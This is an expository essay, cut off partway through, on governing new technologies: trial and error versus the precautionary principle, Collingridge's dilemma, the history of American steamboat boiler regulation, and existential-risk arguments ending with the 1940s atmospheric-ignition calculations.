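# Learning from early harms or taking precautions: how powerful new technologies are governed

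## Two ways to govern a technology whose dangers are not yet known

Technology regulation consists of the laws, agencies and professional habits by which a society decides who may use an invention, on what terms, and who is responsible for any damage it causes. Most regulation is based on experience. Engineers know how bridges fail and doctors know what an overdose of aspirin does, so officials can write rules with those dangers in mind. A new technology has no such record, so officials have to decide how to regulate it before they know what it will do.

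Suppose a manufacturer asks an agency for permission to sell a new pesticide that raised wheat yields by a fifth in field trials. Rats that ate it for two years stayed healthy, but nobody knows how eating bread from the treated wheat for thirty years would affect people, or what the pesticide would do to soil insects across a whole region. The agency can permit sales, monitor hospital and farm records, and tighten the rules if something goes wrong. Or it can refuse until the manufacturer produces evidence of safety, which may take a decade and may never satisfy everyone. People will fall ill if the agency permits a harmful pesticide, but refusing a harmless one will deprive people of cheaper bread, and nobody will be able to identify who they are.

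The agency's evidence is lopsided. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and easy for private parties to capture, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. The manufacturer can show the agency its yields, but any future patients do not yet know that they will be harmed.

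### The terms of the dispute

*Trial and error* means allowing a technology into use and correcting it as harms appear. *Trial without error* means requiring promoters to show that a technology is safe before anyone may try it. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who opposed the second approach, gave it its name. His letter *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), written to the journal *American Scientist* days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, replied to readers who thought the accident had refuted him. He wrote that people who may act only when they know how things will turn out can do nothing new.

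These two rules reflect two strategies for staying safe. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them, as when a householder clears the gutters before the autumn rain. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb a harm, recover from it and cope better next time. A family with savings can recover from a burst pipe, and afterwards it knows where the stopcock is. In an article on risk for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky set out what each strategy needs. To anticipate well, a regulator has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight. It depends on general resources, such as knowledge, wealth, energy and organisation, that people can use to deal with problems they did not foresee.

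Somebody has to build up that stock before the accident. In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), writing about disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, stress that a rapid response depends critically on earlier investment in training, resources and cooperation between organisations. They define resilience to include adapting before a shock as well as recovering after it. So a policy of allowing a technology without preparing for accidents does not count as resilience, even if the government calls it that.

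*Institutional capacity* is the knowledge, laws, organisations, trained people and instruments with which a society can detect and correct a harm. A town has it if it employs a chemist who tests the wells and an official with the authority to close them. Parson treats knowledge (the chemist) and control (the official) as separate conditions, which is useful because a society can have either without the other. A chemist may identify a poisoned well years before anyone gets the authority, money or political support to shut it.

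Some harms are difficult for even a well-equipped town to deal with. *Latent harm* is damage that becomes visible only long after the exposure that caused it, as when a teenager listens to loud music through headphones and goes deaf at fifty. *Irreversible harm* is damage that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only at prohibitive cost or after a very long time. For example, someone who cuts down a three-hundred-year-old oak can plant another, but it will take three centuries to grow as old.

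### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Advocates of anticipation usually appeal to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven harm. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces the principle from international environmental initiatives in the 1970s, through the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the 1980s, to a general principle of European Community law. The rules differ a good deal in strength.

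The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment merely because the science is not yet certain. An agency that suspects the pesticide of killing off soil insects may not decline to act merely because the science is unsettled, but it may decline because the damage looks minor or because the only available measure costs more than it is worth.

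The standard strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. SEHN published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

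Under Wingspread, the agency has a duty to act once there is a credible threat. The manufacturer has to make the case for the pesticide, and gaps in the evidence count against the sale, whereas under Rio the agency still needs some case against the pesticide, even if it is incomplete. Wingspread's threshold is also lower, because the threat need not be serious or irreversible. The participants wrote nothing about cost-effectiveness, but they did ask for an open process and a look at every alternative, including no action.

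How strict the strong form is depends on how much proof the manufacturer must provide, which the statement leaves open. If the manufacturer must prove that no harm will ever occur, the strong form is the same as trial without error, and Wildavsky's objection to proving a negative applies, because the manufacturer would have to rule out one hypothetical harm after another, at enormous expense. If a reasonable set of tests is enough, the strong form comes close to *pre-market approval*, a rule that nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it.

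Critics also attack the weak form. In their article, the Wildavskys quote a 2003 San Francisco ordinance and complain that such rules assume the regulation itself does no damage to health, which is what a regulator ought to check. The complaint is fair against the ordinance as they quote it, but less fair against Rio. Rio refers to "cost-effective" measures, a phrase missing from the San Francisco wording, and a measure that did more harm than good could hardly qualify. Stirling goes further in defending precaution, arguing that, properly applied, it covers every option, including doing nothing, and serves more to steer innovation towards better paths than to block it. He answers the charge that nobody knows how serious "serious" is by saying that no general legal principle works as a complete decision rule, and that proportionality also needs detailed procedures before anyone can apply it.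 That answers the charge of vagueness, but it also means that the choice of procedure, and the people who run it, will settle most real cases.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People on both sides cite the same argument from *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, Collingridge argued, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology, but these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

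His example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things. Parson adds a political cause, which is that groups with an interest in keeping an established technology form around it.

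Supporters of trial and error see this as a reason to keep early rules light. A parliament that restricted cars in 1908 would have been guessing, and could easily have restricted the wrong thing. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours trial and error, treats the dilemma as a version of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019), he proposes making governance more nimble, with agency guidance and shared best practices that officials and firms can revise as they learn.

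A defender of precaution would argue that if a technology becomes so hard to control once it is established, the early years are the easiest time to control it, and a society that waits for proof of harm may get it too late to act. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how scholars of "responsible innovation" have taken the dilemma in roughly this way, as a reason to involve outside experts and the public in decisions before commitments become difficult to reverse.

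Collingridge does not fit neatly into either camp. He thought trying to improve prediction was hopeless, and wanted decisions to be easy to correct instead. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and if they can soon put it right. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because each of these makes changing course slower and more expensive. He thought society should avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps. His approach relies on trial and error, but it gives even people who value learning from mistakes a reason to refuse trials whose mistakes nobody could correct.

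Croy identified a problem with Collingridge's remedy. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 no one could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring for a kind of pollution that no one foresaw. Collingridge's remedy therefore depends on the prediction he had given up on. Croy's solution is to recognise that some consequences are easier to predict than others. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much about cars was familiar by then.

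Parson's review of cases supports Croy here. Most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation involved harms that worked through known flows of material or energy, even where the technology was new. As the article puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". The slow and bitter cases were mostly those in which scientists discovered how a product caused harm only after it was in wide use. Even the successes usually came late. For example, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up. Parson warns that acting late works only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or permanently.

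### Whether a harm can be undone, how large it is and how soon it shows

The size of a harm, its reversibility and the delay before it appears are separate properties, though people often treat them as one in arguments about "catastrophic" technologies. A national blackout is large and immediately obvious but ends when engineers restore power, while a lost fingertip is small but permanent. The problem with asbestos was delay. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time researchers established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Rio wording, "serious or irreversible", treats size and reversibility as separate triggers, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later gave each a principle of its own. Oddly, the wording does not mention delay, which is a large part of what makes waiting for proof harmful.

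The size of a harm affects whether anyone is left in a position to learn from it. Neighbors can learn from a fire that destroys one house, but if a fire destroys the whole town, including the fire station and the records, it is mostly people in the next town who can learn from it.

The usefulness of a lesson from harm depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed, and for whom. A road death is permanent for the person who died, but society can rebuild the junction and have fewer deaths next year. Trial and error has always involved irreversible harm to individuals. The harder case is a loss that society as a whole cannot recover, such as the extinction of a species.

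The longer a product's harm takes to appear, the more people take the risk before anyone knows about it. Suppose that a million people a year start using a product, at a steady rate. If its side effect appears after a week, about 19,000 people have used it by the time of the first cases. If the same side effect takes twenty years to appear, 20 million people have. The delay is harmful but bearable if doctors can cure the injury when they find it. Otherwise, it is too late to prevent most of the damage by the time the side effect is discovered.

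Wildavsky disliked trial without error, but he accepted that trial and error works only when a society can recover from its mistakes. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), an essay he wrote with Weiner for the journal *The Public Interest*, imagines a society so fragile that a slight error could spread into catastrophe. Such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover, and could go on reacting to the rest. Wildavsky and Weiner also saw that the nightmares that might happen are unlimited in number, unlike the evils that already have. A government that guards against whatever is irreversible therefore still needs another way to decide where to stop.

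### Which approach should lead

Few people defend either approach in its pure form. Thierer grants that pre-emptive controls will still be needed in many circumstances, and suggests genetic editing as a likely example. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy. Stirling, who favors precaution, proposes keeping ordinary risk assessment where its probabilities are meaningful and using broader precautionary methods where they are not.

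In practice, regimes also combine strategies. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked whether the United States had escaped disaster from its riskier civilian technologies by luck or partly by design. They examined five hazards, from toxic chemicals to the greenhouse effect. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, trial and error was only one of five kinds of strategy they found in use.

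Proposals for gene drives, genetic changes that engineers design to spread through a wild population, show that the two approaches can be closely combined. GBIRd's *Technology Governance* describes recommendations for testing in phases, from the first research plan to monitoring after release, with researchers fixing in advance the criteria for moving to the next phase. Researchers would learn from each phase as a trial, and use the criteria to try to anticipate problems. The recommendations set no substantive standard, such as how stable a drive must remain as it evolves, so much depends on who judges the results. The Hastings Center's *"Off Ramps Rather than Barricades" in Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises an article in which Gregory Kaebnick and his co-authors defend precaution of this general kind. Such precaution constrains a technology whose outcomes are highly uncertain,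 and they consider it compatible with support for science.

The remaining disagreement is about which approach should lead, and when. In the pesticide example, the agency could approve the product and keep the power to withdraw approval, or refuse it and give the manufacturer a way to overcome the refusal. In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky gave a rule of thumb for choosing: the more we trust the people who come after us to decide wisely, the less we need to anticipate on their behalf. How much trust is reasonable depends on their institutional capacity, which Wildavsky thought a society acquires largely by living through small harms.

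## The argument that small harms teach a society to cope, and the case of exploding steamboat boilers

Wildavsky's claim that societies learn to cope by living through small harms has four premises, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the last.

Wildavsky's argument starts from the weakness of prediction. In his 1979 letter, he wrote that people can foresee a danger only by drawing on experience or theory, so a rule against unsafe experience leaves only theory. He quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who had called the outside world the largest laboratory people will ever have. Simon granted that learning from experience is expensive, but thought trying to work everything out in advance was also expensive and often less reliable.

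The second premise is that early errors reveal faults while doing little harm. Wildavsky wrote that first models are rarely reliable and pioneers suffer for it, but later builders remove the faults and everyone after them benefits. He thought heavy safety demands would make errors larger, because they would raise costs until small producers gave up and leave the work to a few big organisations, where a single mistake could do damage everywhere.

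Third, Wildavsky thought that people who deal with one harm acquire resources they can use against others. A town that forms a fire brigade after a mill burns down can also use the brigade's pumps when the river floods.

The last premise is that forbidding trials makes people less safe, because they lose both the lessons and the benefits of the new technology. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite Peter Huber's estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This estimate supports the case for economic growth in general, but it does not show that any particular dangerous machine makes its users rich enough to offset the danger.

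### The exception for large harms

In his letter on Three Mile Island, Wildavsky told his critics that an accident shows that risk is part of life, and that the useful question about nuclear power was whether the other available sources of energy were any safer. But he would guard in advance against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. He also wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope with the failure of one.

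In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky made an exception for large-scale harm, but he also thought that anticipating harm requires a great deal of knowledge. His exception is therefore much more useful for large harms that people can foresee than for enormous ones that nobody can foresee with any confidence.

Wildavsky mostly relied on early errors being small, but Morone and Woodhouse concluded from studying American regulators that regulators had to help keep them small. In *Averting Catastrophe*, they argued that regulators had combined initial safeguards with deliberate learning from experience. An agency would take precautions against the worst outcomes it could imagine, then tighten or relax them as tests and operating experience came in. The agency still learned a good deal from errors, but the safeguards limited how bad an error could be.

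On either view, a harm builds capacity only if it leads to lasting change. Engineers may find out why the accident happened, a legislature may turn that knowledge into law, and a government may set up a specialised organisation with trained staff to deal with the hazard. All of this takes political will, meaning that voters and politicians are ready to spend money and overrule objectors. Any of these can be missing, and most were missing for decades in the history of the steamboat.

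### Twenty years of explosions without an explanation

Wildavsky chose the example himself. The steam engine, he wrote in his letter, would certainly never have survived a demand for trial without error.

Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat to June 1816, when the *Washington* blew up on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats exploded on the western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country. The western boats used high-pressure engines, which were crude but suited to a region with plenty of wood and few skilled mechanics. Some of the engineers who ran them had apprenticed for only three months.

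As early as 1817, the Philadelphia city council appointed a panel that could not explain why boilers exploded but recommended two precautions. Boilers should be tested, as gunmakers tested barrels, and fitted with two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The council sent the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them.

Explosions continued through the 1820s, and the people who worked with boilers still misunderstood the causes. Some believed that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that a boiler could burst only after a sudden jump in pressure, or that cold water turned violently to steam when it entered an overheated boiler. An explosion usually destroyed the evidence that could have shown its cause, and often killed the engineer.

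In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury Secretary gave about 1,500 dollars to the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted the mechanical arts. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. The institute's investigators built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. They also took boilers to an abandoned quarry to burst them.

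The experiments disproved all three theories. Water did not decompose in the boiler, and a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, just as a fast rise could. When the investigators pumped water into hot steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. They also found that metal weakened when the water no longer covered it.

That last finding helps explain why most boats exploded at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, the water boiled away, and the fire heated bare metal. Rivermen had noticed that low water and explosions went together but did not know why.

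Wildavsky could fairly count the quarry tests as trial and error, since the investigators learned by making boilers fail, but nobody had to die for them to learn this way. The explosions on the rivers had motivated the research and led to its funding, but most of the explanation of why boilers exploded came from the controlled failures.

Few of the people who ran boilers read the institute's report. It went to Congress in 1836 and, apart from the institute's own journal, appeared in only 500 copies. The Patent Office did not print long extracts until 1849, when it ran 10,000 copies. Even then, engineers did not have to read anything. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) reproduces a steamboat captain's account of the *Knoxville*, which blew up at New Orleans in December 1850. He said that a boy had come aboard on the day of the explosion selling a pamphlet on boiler explosions,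 and that the engineer had sent him away, saying he understood his business. The captain was a keen promoter of the pamphlet's author, so he had reason to embellish the story.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already approved a bill, but the House had refused to act until then.

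The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A district judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. Congress did not define what made a boiler safe. Ten years later, the Commissioner of Patents asked port officials about the system, according to *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a legal history of the period (Mashaw, 2008). He found that judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the men they appointed. He also found that hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, and that a captain whose route crossed several districts could take his boat to the most lenient inspector.

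Congress had also relied on punishment, but in ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases. Nine ended in conviction, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries were unwilling to call an engineer's carelessness manslaughter. One of the few technical rules may even have done harm. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and the commissioner learned that opening it by hand could set off an explosion. In 1840 a committee of the U.S. Congress concluded that the Act had improved public safety "in some degree" but fell far short of what was needed.

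The 1852 Act gave inspectors fixed salaries and provided for separate inspectors of hulls and boilers. At least once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler leaks or cracks under this test instead of exploding, so an inspector can find the fault without hurting anyone. A new high-pressure boiler of the standard size could work at 110 pounds per square inch after passing a test at 165. Owners also had to provide an ample supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the danger at the docks.

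Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which they could lose for negligence or for failing to report a known defect. Congress also set up a board of nine supervising inspectors, which wrote detailed rules, heard appeals and collected information about accidents and equipment. The board could go on learning after the public stopped paying attention, and it changed its rules as problems appeared. For example, when it found that districts were licensing pilots by different standards, it required them to get approval from every district on their route.

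### Deaths before and after

In their first annual report, in 1853, the inspectors claimed that explosions had fallen to a fifth of the previous rate and deaths by 75 percent. A correspondent quoted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* (1853) believed that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months. But the magazine's *Steamboat Accidents*, published the same year, was less favorable, and reported seven deaths on the *New World*, whose engineer was known for his experience and caution.

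Langlois and colleagues provide a longer record for the western rivers, combining a revised list of explosions with estimates of traffic in person-miles (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile). The table groups their yearly figures and leaves out 1838, when 282 people died and the first Act came into force partway through the year.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
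|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–37 | 49 | 453 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

After the 1852 Act, the death rate was about 70 percent lower than in the seven years before it. The first year was unusually good, with ten deaths in 1853. Deaths rose to 114 in 1854, but most of the improvement lasted.

Historians disagree about how much the law improved safety. John Burke, whose 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" is the classic account, presented the unregulated system as a failure. He drew on Louis Hunter's estimate that some 3,270 people died between 1816 and 1848, and argued that the deaths, together with pressure from scientists and engineers, weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues reply that boilers were becoming safer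 per person-mile long before Congress acted effectively, as mechanics made a series of small improvements. In a regression that controls for the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, they found no effect from the 1838 Act. They estimate that the rate of explosions after the 1852 Act was about 65 percent below what the other factors would predict.

Their point about the trend is right for explosions but much weaker for deaths. Mechanics were making explosions less likely per mile traveled, but the death rate was higher in 1846–52 than in 1839–45 because the average explosion killed twelve people instead of seven. Owners were running larger boats with more people aboard.

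The 65 percent figure probably overstates the law's effect. Around 1850 owners were also adopting better water gauges, stronger boiler heads and the "doctor pump", a separate pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. A regression on 36 years of data cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the inspections. Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward as if nothing had changed in 1852. The actual rate of explosions was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853, but nearly three-fifths of it by 1860. On that projection, a good part of the improvement would have come anyway, and the law brought it some years earlier. With more than 2 billion person-miles of travel a year, even a few years' difference saved many lives.

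### Why it took thirty-six years

Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, thirty-six years after the explosion on the *Washington*. It adopted the pressure test and the locked valve that the Philadelphia panel had recommended in 1817. Nobody understood the causes of the explosions well until 1836, which explains some of the delay, but the law came sixteen years after that.

Jurisdiction was one obstacle to regulation. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but a boat from Pittsburgh to New Orleans passed through the waters of ten states, and only Congress could regulate the whole trip. Its members doubted that they knew enough to write technical rules, and many thought the government should leave private business alone.

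Hunter thought that the shock of individual disasters close to home moved legislators more than the total number of deaths did. The history of both Acts supports this. Congress acted in 1838 after the *Moselle* exploded, and according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second Act. That number is hard to reconcile with the 238 deaths that Langlois and colleagues report for the western rivers in all of 1852, though the entry covers the entire country. Western boat owners also helped, as they wanted a new inspection system, partly so that the government would pay for it.

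In Britain, deaths and government inquiries did not lead to regular state inspection of boilers on land. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how these boilers killed many people in the middle of the century, prompting the inquiries and repeated demands for action. A factory boiler explosion usually killed a few workers, whereas Mashaw suggests that the American public was aroused by the large number of deaths in a single steamboat explosion.

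### How well the premises hold up

The history of steamboats supports Wildavsky on several points. Nobody in 1807 could have written the 1852 Act, and if Congress had insisted on proof of safety, it would have kept steam off the rivers and done great harm to the people who lived along them. But a ban was not the only alternative to leaving boilers unregulated. The Philadelphia panel proposed cheap safeguards only a year after the first deaths, without knowing why boilers exploded. If inspectors had applied even a rough pressure test from the 1820s, when traffic was still light, engineers could have gone on learning and fewer passengers would have died. That approach is much closer to what Morone and Woodhouse recommend than to relying on explosions to learn what was unsafe. The main doubt is whether anyone could have found competent inspectors so early, since it was still hard in 1838.

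Most of the dead had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Passengers could not judge whether a boiler was safe, and the *Moselle* had just picked up a group of immigrants when it exploded. The victims' families seldom received compensation, since few people sued and many owners had no money to pay damages. Wildavsky's closest answer to this objection is that somebody always bears a risk, so the question is who bears which one. Refusing a technology also harms people who never agreed to it, especially the poor, who pay more for the alternatives. This is a good argument against treating a ban as harmless, but it does not justify making passengers bear a risk that an owner could have removed with a second valve.

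People can also draw the wrong lesson. After 1852 the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, a device that used a low-melting alloy to warn of an overheating boiler. The idea came out of the federally funded research, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried the guard. Bernhardt found that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use. Wildavsky could reply that experience corrected this mistake too, but the correction took several years, during which officials treated engineers who were right about the device as obstacles to safety.

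A good law also did not guarantee that people would keep applying it. The 1852 Act was still in force in April 1865, when the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded with Union soldiers returning from prison camps and running with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people. In 1871 Congress put the inspection service under central control.

The capacity built to deal with one hazard carried over only partly to others. As Wildavsky would expect, the inspectors went on to write rules about collisions, fires and life preservers. Yet of the 474 steamboat deaths that Scientific American reported for 1860, explosions caused 80 and collisions 308, with nearly all the collision deaths in the sinking of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the weak 1838 system for many years. Boilers on land had no comparable federal inspection,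 and in 1897 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company still counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States. The legal precedent spread further than the engineering. In 1874 a Senate committee cited the steamboat Acts to show that Congress could regulate the railways.

Boilers were also an unusually easy hazard to learn from. They burst suddenly and in front of witnesses, and even after the *Sultana* disaster the rest of the country could investigate and make improvements. Their history provides no evidence about errors that destroy the people who would have to correct them. Wildavsky's main protection against very large failures was variety, so that people could turn to another technology when one failed. That works when a city loses one of its power stations, but not against a danger that a single user could impose on everyone. For such dangers he has only his exception,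 under which officials must identify the most dangerous possibilities in advance. If people predict as badly as he believed, officials will sometimes choose the wrong ones and may have no chance to correct the mistake.

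## The argument for precaution when a failure cannot be undone, and the question whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Advocates of precaution point to failures that, unlike the steamboat explosions, would give people no chance to learn and do better. Such a failure might leave no survivors, or it might leave no time to change course because it would keep spreading after everyone had noticed it, as a harmful organism could once established in the wild. Trial and error cannot protect a society from these failures, so the society needs good evidence of safety before the first trial.

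Wildavsky accepted much of this when he made his exception for large harms. But the argument assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies might fail irreversibly and can get good evidence of safety without trying them. American physicists had to attempt both in 1942, when one of them suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

### Jonas and Bostrom on risking everything

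The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the moral case for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Evolution, he wrote, works through small changes, none of which puts everything at risk, so it can tolerate countless mistakes. Modern technology moves in large, fast steps and lacks this safeguard. Jonas concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of success. In his view, a statesman may take enormous risks to save his country from a terrible evil, but not merely to make it richer. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, he argued, because humanity, unlike an individual, has no right to choose its own death.

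He gave little guidance on how credible a forecast of disaster has to be. This is a serious gap because anyone can predict disaster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to particular dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that trial and error is unworkable for such risks because there is no chance to learn from the error. He also thought people are badly prepared for them. Humanity has developed habits and institutions for coping with fires, wars and epidemics through long experience, but it has never lived through an existential disaster. This argument challenges Wildavsky, who expected institutional capacity to grow out of small harms.

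Bostrom counted the first atomic test as the first existential risk people had created. Physicists now know the bomb could not have ignited the air, but he thought a risk exists whenever what people know at the time gives them reason to assign the disaster some probability.

### How small risks add up to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use the mathematics of gambling to make the argument. A gambler who loses most of his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has nothing left to bet, which mathematicians call ruin.

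Suppose each independent trial of a technology carries a probability *p* of ruin. The probability of ruin within *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, this probability is about 1 percent after a hundred trials, 9.5 percent after a thousand, 63 percent after ten thousand, and over 99 percent after fifty thousand. Someone who considers each trial separately will find each one reasonable and keep accepting them until ruin is almost certain.

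The calculation depends on the risk being the same in every trial. That is a reasonable assumption for nuclear missiles kept on alert for decades, since each year brings new chances of a false alarm, but not for a danger that depends on a law of nature. If one bomb does not ignite the air, an identical bomb the next day almost certainly will not either, so nearly all the risk is in the first trial. If a risk of one in ten thousand halved with every trial, the total would stay below two in ten thousand however many trials there were.

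Regulators usually estimate a risk by counting past harms, but Taleb and colleagues argue that this cannot work for ruin, because the first occurrence would also be the last. They compare this with the 2008 financial crash. Data from the 1980s onwards had shown so much stability that people named the period "the great moderation", and anyone who relied on them had no warning of the crash.

Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, because it lasts forever, and conclude that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. But if every available option carries some tiny probability of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, and comparing expected losses can't show which is best. They reply that people can treat some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That reply applies only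 to things that have already occurred in nature. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if it had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that.

### Whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American bomb, suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). The fusion would release more heat, which would cause more fusion, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere.

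Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, dismissed the idea almost at once. Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium project in Chicago, was more worried. According to a later account by the novelist Pearl Buck, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an internal report in 1943. Historians usually cite a later account, Los Alamos report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. That was more than a year after the first test, although Hackaday places the report about six months before it. The report's reasoning probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but nobody has shown that the two are identical.

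Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a patch of very hot air could produce energy faster than it lost it. If so, the patch would heat the surrounding air and the reaction would spread; otherwise, the patch would cool and the reaction would stop.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough, but nobody had measured how often this happens. The three physicists therefore assumed that the nuclei reacted every time they touched. This gave each nucleus a target area, or "cross section", of two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The measured cross sections for neutrons reacting with nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. Throughout the calculation, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

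The energy loss was easier to work out. At such temperatures electrons break free of their atoms. The fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons, and the electrons give it off as radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so the radiation escapes and carries the heat away.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. But they found it disquieting that the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

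A margin of 1.6 would be alarming only if a bomb could produce that temperature over a large enough region. They estimated that the hot region had to be a sphere about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would escape a smaller one before giving up their energy. Heating that much air to that temperature would require the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, and the first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even then, the reaction would be stopped by Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton. In a large fireball, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and take more energy from them, which would quench the burning after it had spread about a hundred metres.

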